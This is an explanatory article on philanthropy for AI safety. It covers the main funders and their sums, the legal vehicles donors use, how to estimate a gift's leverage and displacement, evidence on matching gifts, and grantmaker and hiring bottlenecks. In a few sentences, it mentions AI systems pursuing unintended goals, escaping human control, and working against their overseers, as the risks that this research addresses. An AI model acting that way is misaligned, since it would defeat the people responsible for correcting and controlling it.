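# How very wealthy people can fund AI safety and existential-risk reduction, and how giving compares with working in the field

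## Who pays for work on AI safety

AI safety is research, policy work and institution-building meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Such harms include cyberattacks and engineered pathogens that people create with a model's help, and AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended and escape human control. The worst of these would be existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are also classed as existential risks, and some AI safety donors fund work on them too. The field is urgent because of the prospect of transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

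AI companies employ safety teams, and several governments run institutes that test new models. Most other work on AI safety depends on donations. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz is the largest donor in the field, gave the usual reason for this in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre on philanthropy. She said that companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reasons to make sure that it enters the world safely.

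### What the donations pay for

The largest sums go to technical research. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser to donors called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. According to Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, this was its largest AI safety grant ever. The post also reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use an AI system safely even if the system is working against its overseers, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects public data on how fast AI is advancing.

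Donors also pay for model testing, partly because the public bodies that do it are small. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help close gaps in this testing. Founders Pledge says regulators have the authority to test the most advanced models but lack the means to test for the right risks or to compare results between laboratories.

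Policy work covers think tanks, legal research and campaigns. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* notes that donations supported the campaign that stopped a proposed moratorium on AI regulation by US states. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity funded mainly by Coefficient, so it is not a neutral judge of what such grants achieve. Training grants are often very small. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, had made 1,276 grants worth about $9 million by November 2026, many of them to people changing careers. Some money also goes to public communication. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for news coverage of AI.

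### The main funders

The best public tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors can fund public project proposals. Manifund last updated it on 1 November 2026. The table gives the bulletin's figures in millions of US dollars, with a dash where it has none.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Chiefly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
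| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no outside donations | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | A pool of more than a dozen donors | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
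| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Grants, including from Coefficient | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | – | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations and a seed grant from its predecessor | 1 | 4 |
| **Sum of the rows** | | **566** | **1,852** |

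AI safety received about $9 million in 2017 and about $570 million in 2025, and it may receive about $1.85 billion in 2026. The group 80,000 Hours guesses that donors had given the field less than $5 billion in total by the middle of 2026. If that is right, a large part of its total funding arrived in the last two years.

I would not rely on the second digit of either sum, and some errors make the sums too high while others make them too low.

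Some money appears twice, including the $29 million that Moskovitz supplies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, the roughly $5 million he planned to put into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the three-year, $25.6 million grant that Coefficient gave BlueDot in 2025. Other money is missing. Astralis has a dash for 2025, although it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and Coefficient's public grants database omits the $160 million for Resolution.

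Several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all the causes it supports.

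Even for a finished year, Coefficient Giving's total depends on which grants are counted. Manifund gets $409 million for 2025 by adding two of Coefficient's funds, but one of them covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient also counts commitments, so a three-year grant made in 2026 raises the 2026 total even though part of it pays for work in 2028.

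### The people behind the money

Moskovitz made his fortune by co-founding Facebook and later the software company Asana. He and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, most of it to causes other than AI. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient who posts as lukeprog, expected Good Ventures alone to give about $1 billion for AI in 2026, with more to come from other donors whom Coefficient advises.

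Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has paid for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants since 2019. He is putting $34 million into its main 2026 round and has offered another $10 million to Lightcone Commons. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund academic science broadly, and AI safety is a small part of that funding. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years.

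Coefficient accounts for 72% of the table's total for 2025 and 54% for 2026. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares. Dividing one by the index gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. Although the table lists 13 names, the index is 0.54 for 2025, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders, and 0.33 for 2026, equivalent to three.

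The fall from 72% to 54% is also uncertain. It depends mostly on the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis, which together account for $650 million of the 2026 sum and whose figures are among the least certain in the table. If those four gave half of what the bulletin expects, Coefficient's share would be 65%. Counting by person barely changes the 54% figure, since Moskovitz and Tuna supply about 55% of the expected total whether his $34 million for the two smaller funds is part of Good Ventures' $1 billion or additional to it.

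With so few backers, the field is exposed to whatever happens to them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes are heavily invested in AI, in which case a crash in AI shares would hurt several of the funders in the table at once. Few people direct the money, perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide according to JulianHazell (2026) in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. New donors may make funding less concentrated, especially those at Anthropic, whose seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

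### How large the sums are

The $1.85 billion is very little compared with what the industry spends. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly $400 for every dollar that donors are likely to give to AI safety. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day on average, which is more than a full year of the donations in the table.

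The comparison is crude. Some of that capital spending has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, and the donation figures leave out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. Safety research also doesn't need to match spending on data centres to be useful. But the gap is large enough that no donor in the table could realistically outspend the companies.

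AI safety is well funded compared with other work on existential risk. Coefficient Giving gave $30 million for biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. It gave $168 million for AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, between five and six times as much as for biosecurity in each year. 80,000 Hours estimates that total philanthropy for biosecurity is about $1 billion a year, but only a small fraction of it concerns pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe.

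Moskovitz and Tuna still give more to global health than to biosecurity, and the amounts are comparable to what they give to AI. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. That averages $1.5 billion a year.

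### The legal forms of a giving fortune

Rich people in the United States who want to give on this scale can write cheques directly to charities, but most first set up a vehicle to hold the money. The choice affects tax, secrecy and how quickly the money must be paid out.

Wealthy donors have traditionally given through private foundations, charities that usually draw their money from one family or company. The donor gets a tax deduction when the money goes in. In return, the foundation must distribute at least 5% of its assets each year, as the accountants Miranda and Brown explain. It also owes 1.39% of its net investment income in tax, according to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income*. A foundation with $1 billion would have to pay out roughly $50 million a year. If it paid only $40 million, it would owe 30% of the missing $10 million, or $3 million, for each year the shortfall lasted.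 The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* describes a further tax of 100% if the foundation does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice. Foundations must also file public tax returns that list their grants.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and can recommend grants even years later, while the charity legally owns the money. The fund costs little to run and offers more privacy than a foundation, since outsiders generally cannot see which account a grant came from.

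Some donors prefer a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business that they own. They get no tax deduction until the money reaches a charity, but the LLC is exempt from the 5% rule, has to disclose far less, and can invest in companies and spend on politics as well as make gifts. Marcus Owens, a tax lawyer who once ran the part of the US tax agency that oversees charities, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using For-Profits to Funnel Big Sums to Charities Raises Transparency Concerns* that an LLC would give Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan "absolute control and complete privacy". That privacy is one reason tallies like Manifund's contain so many estimates.

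Large donors often combine these forms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *John and Laura Arnold Join Other Billionaires* (2019) described how the Arnolds brought a foundation of nearly $2 billion, an LLC, a donor-advised fund and a social-welfare group into one organization so that they could rely more on political advocacy. A social-welfare group is a nonprofit that may lobby much more freely than a charity, but gifts to it are not deductible. Moskovitz and Tuna use a similar combination. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists a private foundation, an investment company that donates its net earnings to the foundation, and a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

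Advised giving can be done through any of these legal vehicles. The donor keeps the money there and pays or trusts someone else to find the grants. Good Ventures, for example, has no staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Coefficient's staff investigate and recommend grants, and the money then comes from the Good Ventures Foundation, from donor-advised funds, or from Coefficient's own public charity or social-welfare group. Tuna and Moskovitz hold two of the four board seats at the LLC that employs the grant investigators.

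Other donors can also use Coefficient's staff. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that these donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025. Coefficient looks for donors who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those who give over $100,000.

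## What leverage means for a donor

In philanthropy, leverage is the effect of a gift per dollar, compared with what would have happened without the gift. Nobody can observe that alternative, so every estimate of leverage depends partly on a guess about what other people would have done.

A large gift can have little leverage. If someone gives $100 million to a project that another funder was about to pay for in full, the project ends up with the same budget it would have had anyway. The effect of the gift is whatever the other funder does with the $100 million it saved.

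Average results can mislead a donor too. GiveWell rates programmes in multiples of a benchmark derived from giving cash to people in poverty. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, puts GiveWell's latest grant for malaria nets at roughly 16 times the benchmark. But donors have already paid for those nets, and GiveWell's threshold for new grants is now 6 times the benchmark, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The marginal (next) dollar given probably funds something rated closer to 6 times the benchmark than 16.

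Fundraising groups often advertise a "multiplier", the number of dollars they raise for each dollar they spend. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a report for Founders Pledge, shows how much that number can shrink. In its example, a fundraiser spends $10 to raise $100 that would not otherwise have been donated, a gross multiplier of 10. Most of the fundraiser's staff could have earned and donated a good deal in other jobs, and subtracting those lost donations lowers the multiplier to about 4.2. Much of the money also goes to weaker charities, and adjusting for that lowers it to about 2.4. Flynn-Do warns that such estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

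### Displacement and the additional share

Displacement happens when a gift leads other funders to move their own money elsewhere. Say a donor gives $10 million to a research group, and other funders respond by moving $4 million that they had planned to give it to projects half as valuable per dollar. The group has only $6 million more than it would have had. The $4 million still does as much good as $2 million would have done at the group, so the gift is worth $8 million in all. Its additional share, the fraction of a gift's value that remains after displacement, is 0.8. As a formula:

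a = 1 − d × (1 − v)

Here a is the additional share, d is the displaced money as a fraction of the gift (0.4 in the example), and v is the value per dollar of that money's new use divided by that of its old use (0.5). If the other funders' next choice is just as good, v is 1 and displacement loses no value, even if they withdraw every dollar. If they waste the $4 million, a falls to 0.6. A gift that attracts money has a negative d, so a is above 1.

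GiveWell's *The fungibility question* gives real estimates for a programme that protects children with malaria drugs during the rainy season. GiveWell estimated the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme if GiveWell did not at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It judged that a dollar the Global Fund, the larger of the two, spent elsewhere would do about 14% as much good as a dollar spent on the programme. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an additional share of about 0.83 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo. GiveWell rated the programme as around 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, and displacement accounts for more than half of that gap.

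When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". The guesses also predate the 2025 cuts in foreign aid, which probably made other funders less likely to step in. GiveWell has tried to improve on them with a grant for research into why other funders leave these gaps open. *Center for Global Development* (2024), GiveWell's account of the grant, calls displacement a major uncertainty in its analyses of its top charities.

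Displacement can also give donors a reason to hide their plans. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill the same charity's funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she does best by giving elsewhere, and Bob reasons the same way about her. A large funder can avoid this standoff by "splitting", or promising a fixed percentage of the gap whatever others do, so that a small donor's dollar adds a dollar to the charity's budget. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging*, a 2016 blog post, points out that when an unfilled gap carries over, the large funder may cover part of it the next year.

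### The $1 billion commitment to GiveWell

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and in July 2026 it raised the sum to $1 billion. Coefficient explains in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it expected much more money to reach global health in later years. It wanted to fund good programmes before then and help charities grow enough to use the money. Coefficient called the increase a one-off surge, but additional commitments that Reid later announced extend the higher level of giving through 2028.

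How much of the extra $825 million was additional depends partly on GiveWell's other donors, who gave $307 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). If they had responded by moving that much to causes half as valuable, d would be 0.37 and a would be 0.81. Even if they had moved it to something worthless, a would be 0.63, because the commitment is much larger than what they gave.

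The extra money buys less per dollar than earlier money did. GiveWell had cut its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 earlier in the year because it expected more funding, and it estimates that the change may lead to about $90 million in grants it might not otherwise have made. Coefficient will now pay up to $100 for an additional year of healthy life through its global health grants, twice as much as before.

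Displacement can also happen in the opposite direction, when other donors' gifts to GiveWell displace Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient decides how much to give GiveWell partly by comparing its own alternatives with the best programmes GiveWell cannot otherwise afford. In the most extreme case, every dollar another donor gives GiveWell would lead Coefficient to move a dollar to its other global health work. Coefficient sets its bar for that work at roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units, against GiveWell's 6, so v and a would both be 0.75.

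The 0.75 figure depends heavily on how Coefficient Giving converts between the two sets of units, and it changed that conversion by 44% in 2025. Under the old conversion, its bar would be about 6.5 in GiveWell's units, and displacement would cause no loss of value. A donor who thinks poorly of Coefficient's other projects should use a much lower v.

Coefficient's $1 billion was about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in all of 2026. Coefficient thought it "perfectly rational" for other donors to see somewhat less need to give to GiveWell as a result, but that they could easily take this too far. Lewars, who advises large donors, told most people to keep giving. A programme at 6 times the benchmark is still very good, and more money can lead GiveWell to find more programmes, because it only investigates grants that it expects to be able to pay for. GiveWell's recent growth supports this.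 It more than doubled its research staff in two years, and in the first half of 2026 it committed almost as much as in all of 2025.

For people who give millions, Lewars was more concerned that a gift might sit unspent for some time. Lewars advised them to watch whether GiveWell's unspent balance grows and to consider programmes that GiveWell does not cover. Lewars discloses running a fund and an advisory business that would benefit if donors considered those programmes.

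### How a gift gains leverage

A donor can gain leverage by paying for what others neglect, as GiveWell did with its $276 million grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The country has around 11% of the world's malaria deaths, but the Global Fund gives no more than 10% of its malaria money to any one country. GiveWell estimates in *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* that the grant will lead to the distribution of 92 million nets, 46 million of which would not otherwise have reached anyone. That is $3 per net, or $6 per additional net if the money the grant displaces does no good elsewhere.

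GiveWell expects its grant to bring net campaigns to about 16 provinces that would otherwise have missed them. It based this estimate on conversations with officials and other funders, and on an early ranking of which provinces the national malaria programme would serve first. GiveWell is estimating the effect of its own grant, and it says it isn't certain which provinces would have gone without.

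Coefficient supplies more than half of the money in AI safety, so neglected work is often work that it has overlooked or turned down. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that adding a second funder of the same size would be better than doubling the first. This seems plausible, because the same staff with twice the money would probably repeat many of their oversights. A new donor who copies Coefficient's choices may therefore lose much of the advantage of being a separate funder.

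Private donors can also take risks that governments avoid, because donors do not have to defend a failure to voters. Jaan Tallinn has offered a prize of at least $5 million for starting independently supervised inspections in which rival AI laboratories help check one another's security. Manifund listed the prize as open, with no deadline, in November 2026. It is too early to measure any leverage. If the inspections never happen, Tallinn can spend the money on something else. If they do happen, it will be hard to tell whether the laboratories acted because of the prize or pressure from regulators.

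Seeding an organisation that others later support can have very high leverage, and GiveWell is an example. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left the hedge fund Bridgewater to run it, starting with donations from their colleagues, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. Good Ventures began a partnership with GiveWell in 2012 and became one of its main funders, and Coefficient grew out of that partnership.

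Those colleagues don't deserve credit for all the billions that followed. The founders might have found the money elsewhere, and their own work surely mattered more than any single early cheque. The example is also a success viewed in hindsight, and a fair estimate of the leverage of seed money would have to include all the organisations that started similarly and failed.

### Matching and conditional gifts

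Donors who want to attract other people's money often offer to match gifts, for example by adding one dollar for every dollar others give. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested this in a real fundraising drive. In August 2005, a liberal US civil liberties group wrote to 50,083 previous donors. A random third received an ordinary appeal. The rest received a letter saying that a fellow member would add one, two or three dollars for every dollar they gave. Karlan and List also varied the maximum size of the match and the example donation in the letter, but neither made much difference.

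The bottom two rows of the table are calculations from their results.

| | No match | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who gave | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Donations per letter, without the match | $0.81 | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| Match money per letter | – | $0.94 | $2.05 | $2.81 |
| Extra donations per dollar of match money | – | 13 cents | 10 cents | 4 cents |

In Karlan and List's experiment with fundraising letters, offering a match raised donations per letter by 19% and the share of people who gave by 22%. Raising the ratio above one to one had no statistically detectable further effect. Across all the matched letters, roughly $65,000 of match money brought in about $5,100 of extra donations, or 8 cents per match dollar. Recipients could rightly believe that each dollar they gave would bring in a matching dollar, but the person offering the match came nowhere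 near doubling what others gave.

Even the 8 cents is uncertain. The match raised donations per letter by 55% in states that George W. Bush had won in 2004, but had little effect elsewhere. Karlan and List also counted only gifts made within a month, so some donors may just have given earlier than they otherwise would have. They cite an experiment in Zurich in which students who had received a match gave less in the long run than the control group.

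Announcing a large gift may work better than using it as a match. The Bavarian State Opera tried both in 2006, in letters to 22,512 recent ticket buyers. J-PAL's *The Impact of Alternative Fundraising Schemes on Charitable Giving in Germany* reports that the average donation was €74.30 after an ordinary appeal, €132 when the letter mentioned that an anonymous donor had committed €60,000, and €92.30 when the letter offered the same money as a one-to-one match. The share of people who gave hardly changed. Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* mentions an exception among poorer donors in Kyrgyzstan, where matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people.

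Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, combined 137 estimates from 26 papers on matches and rebates. They found an average elasticity of −2.44 for matches, but their measure of total donations includes the match money itself. Under the formula they use when a paper reports no elasticity, a one-to-one match would have an elasticity of −2 even if nobody changed their own gift, so −2.44 means that people give about 11% more of their own money. They also found signs that publication bias had exaggerated the average.

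This evidence comes mostly from small gifts, and Karlan and List left out anyone who had previously given more than $1,000. Millionaires can and should ask each other directly what they would do without a match, because the value of a match depends on what would otherwise happen to the matching money. If the matching donor would have given it to the same charity anyway, or to an equally good one, another person's dollar adds only a dollar. The match adds value only if the money would otherwise have gone to something worse or stayed in the bank. The same applies to corporate matches, including Anthropic's for its employees.

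Tallinn's prize for inspections includes a match of this kind. He offers $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a rate of 1:2. Manifund gives the maximum prize as $20 million, which implies that he adds one dollar for every two from other funders. Another donor's dollar therefore increases the prize by $1.50. If Tallinn would otherwise have spent his 50 cents on something half as valuable as the prize, the donor's dollar is worth $1.25. If he would have spent it on something just as valuable, the donor's dollar is worth $1.

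Tallinn also offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors choose grants together, on condition that others gave $10 million. The launch announcement listed about $14 million from others, including roughly $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. On those figures, Moskovitz was the only donor whose withdrawal could have lost the round Tallinn's $10 million.

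The round's growth from an expected $15–25 million to about $45 million is weak evidence that the condition worked, since nobody knows how much people would have given without it. Some of the money clearly wasn't new to the field. About $2 million came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing and spending what it had left. Moskovitz and Tallinn already give heavily to AI safety through other channels, and Tallinn would probably have spent much of his $10 million on similar work if the condition had failed.

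### Several donors, one result

Conditional gifts make it easy to count the same result more than once. Suppose a project needs $20 million to start, and two donors will each give $10 million only if the other does. Each can truthfully say the project would not exist without them, but if both take credit for all of it, they have claimed $40 million of work from a $20 million project.

The grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is an example of this. GiveWell calls the $276 million its largest grant ever. Coefficient Giving (2026) also announced it as "Coefficient Giving’s Largest Grant Ever: $276 Million", but said that $212 million of this was its own. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys the nets, reports $347 million in donations for its 2026 financial year, including a GiveWell grant that appears to be the same one. Anyone who added up the three organisations'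 figures would count the same $276 million three times, as $828 million.

Dividing credit in proportion to money contributed is better but still requires choosing which funders to count. Coefficient paid 77% of the grant, but the grant covers only about 30% of the cost of distributing the nets, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*. Most of the remaining $140 million or so should come from the Global Fund. Because the nets do little good until they are distributed, there is a case for including that money, which cuts Coefficient's share to 51%.

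The right method depends on the purpose. A donor deciding whether to give should ask what the gift would change, given what others are likely to do, even if someone else could claim the same result. Adding up results across donors requires shares that sum to 100%. The Shapley value is one way to calculate them. It averages what each donor adds over every order in which the donors could have joined. In the $20 million example, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds the whole project, so each gets half the credit.

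When money passes through several organisations, the simplest rule is to count it only where a charity finally spends it. Fundraisers need a further rule, because they can look effective by collecting from people who would have given to good causes anyway. When counting what a fundraising group raises towards its own costs, Flynn-Do includes money from the general public but leaves out money from Founders Pledge's members.

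## What money can buy, and what it cannot buy quickly

Even money that no other donor would have given can produce little extra work. Some of it may sit in an account for a year, and some may raise the pay of people who would have done the same job anyway. The conversion share, c, is the fraction of extra money that becomes extra useful work. It depends on a field's absorptive capacity, which is the amount the field can spend well in a given period, and it falls once donors give more than that amount.

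In a made-up example, a donor gives $100 million. Grantmakers, the people who find, investigate and recommend projects, place $80 million of it in the first year. The projects spend $60 million on staff and $20 million on computing power, but half of the staff money goes on higher pay for work that would have happened anyway. The gift therefore buys $30 million of extra labour and $20 million of extra computing power that year, so c, the share of the gift that buys extra resources, is 0.5. If the last $20 million goes out in the second year and buys extra resources at the same rate as the first $80 million, c over the two years is about 0.63.

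A donor can estimate a gift's effect by multiplying the share of its value that remains after displacement by the share of the money that becomes extra work. If those shares are 80% and 50%, the gift achieves 40% of what its size suggests.

### Finding and vetting projects

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the grants would usually be delayed another year. Muehlhauser was advertising the job, but the numbers are believable. Donors may give $1.85 billion in 2026, which averages $31–62 million for each of the perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. The Counterfactual, a blog with its own plan for spending billions on AI safety, reports that three investigators on Coefficient's technical team placed $140 million in 2025, or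 about $47 million each.

If a project loses a fifth of its value by starting a year late, delaying $30 million in funding for such projects by a year does as much damage as losing $6 million.

Reading applications is only part of a grantmaker's job. Coefficient's staff also look for work that nobody is doing, recruit someone to start it and help the new organisation get going. This takes far more time per dollar than reading applications, and Coefficient closed an open call for proposals to free up staff time for it.

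Scott Alexander, a blogger who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, doubted that so much money had to wait for staff. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study and test AI models; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The fund takes on grantmakers for a month or two, and they send millions of dollars to groups like these on fairly simple reasoning. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

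Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It may want funders other than Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
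- Its renewal may be in the queue, with nobody free to look at it.

Muehlhauser added that Alexander might not have heard about a recent large grant. Muehlhauser also guessed that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants went to groups in one of these four situations, and knew of discouraging information about some others. In any case, the new grantmakers would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, whereas the fund, as far as Muehlhauser knew, almost only responds to applications.

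They also disagreed about hiring. A former Coefficient grantmaker had told Alexander that the real shortage was of people with six or more years' experience, and Alexander complained that this made general appeals for applicants misleading. Muehlhauser replied that recent graduates often do well in the generalist jobs, but that Coefficient can hire only a limited number of them before it needs more experienced managers.

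I find Muehlhauser's reply only partly convincing. His first two reasons have nothing to do with a shortage of staff, and a new donor with a slightly lower bar could fill those gaps quickly. The other two come from a lack of staff time, but a simple rule, such as automatic top-ups for grantees that are doing well, might release some of the money. But Alexander's five examples add up to $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Funding all of them would use little of the billions that may follow Anthropic's stock-market debut.

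Coefficient Giving's own procedures were also part of the problem. By September, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It committed $352 million in August alone, but still described staff time as the main limit on its impact.

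Faster approval leaves less time for vetting. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a nationally representative survey to estimate how productive researchers believe they are, based on what they would give up for more resources. The distribution was very skewed. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that allocating the same budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars, and they see large gains from better ways of spotting talented scientists. If AI safety researchers differ as much, a careless choice of whom to fund could do more harm than a few months' delay.

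### Founders, staff and managers

Very large grants can help funders give more despite the shortage of grantmakers, because a $100 million project does not take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $1 million one. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $300 million, nearly 30% of what it expects to commit to AI safety this year.

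The recipients then have to hire. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of the grant is firm. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. This seems sensible, because Coefficient can use the $52 million elsewhere if Resolution can't find good people.

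Resolution's founders were already working on alignment, some at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and others at Timaeus, a research nonprofit, so some of the work Resolution pays for is not new. The gain is whatever they achieve together beyond what they would have achieved in their old jobs. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams already limits how much money funders can use, and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. It has no current plans to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring.

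Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to start ambitious AI safety organisations and says that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". Coefficient is also setting up a network of talent scouts, offering a bounty for successful referrals, and holding pitch days and workshops with other groups. It thinks that many staff at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Some of those staff may already work on safety, in which case their old teams would lose what the new organisations gain. The programme launched in September and has no results to judge yet.

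Bringing in new people also takes years. MATS got its first $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Its first group had five fellows. It now trains several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

The United States rapidly expanded medical research funding by doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found little clear evidence that this increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Laboratories took on many more postdocs (researchers in temporary posts), but the number of senior scientists leading projects barely changed. The budget then stopped growing,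 and by 2007 it had lost about 11% of its real value. Many researchers who had trained during the boom struggled to start independent careers.

Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the extra money may have produced more or better science than these counts show, since nobody knows what would have happened without it. But they suspect that the speed of the increase wasted some of the money. In their model, the cost of expanding rises faster than the size of the expansion. For example, if disruption grows with the square of the number of people hired each year, hiring 100 people at once causes 10,000 units of disruption, while hiring 20 a year for five years causes 2,000.

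Slow growth is a poor option if transformative AI is only a few years away. Coefficient's answer is to help organisations expand now, before most of the new money arrives.

### Pay and the supply of researchers

Most research spending goes on salaries. If the number of researchers can't grow as fast as the budget, some of the extra money will raise their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of US households. Government research spending raised scientists' and engineers' wages significantly, above all in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the findings, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such gains, so a general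 rise in engineers' pay is unlikely to explain the result.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high because they ignore this effect. The true figure would then be 67 to 77% of the usual one, so the $80 million placed in the first year of the example $100 million gift would buy $53–62 million of extra work. Goolsbee also found that private companies had to pay more for the same scientists, which reduced the companies' own research. In AI, the companies are much richer than the donors, so it is mostly the companies that raise what donors must pay for researchers.

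How much extra labour the money buys depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in the number of workers when wages rise by 1%. If the elasticity is e, a field that spends 1% more on total pay gets about e/(1 + e)% more labour, and the rest goes on higher wages. An elasticity of 1 gives the one-half in the example.

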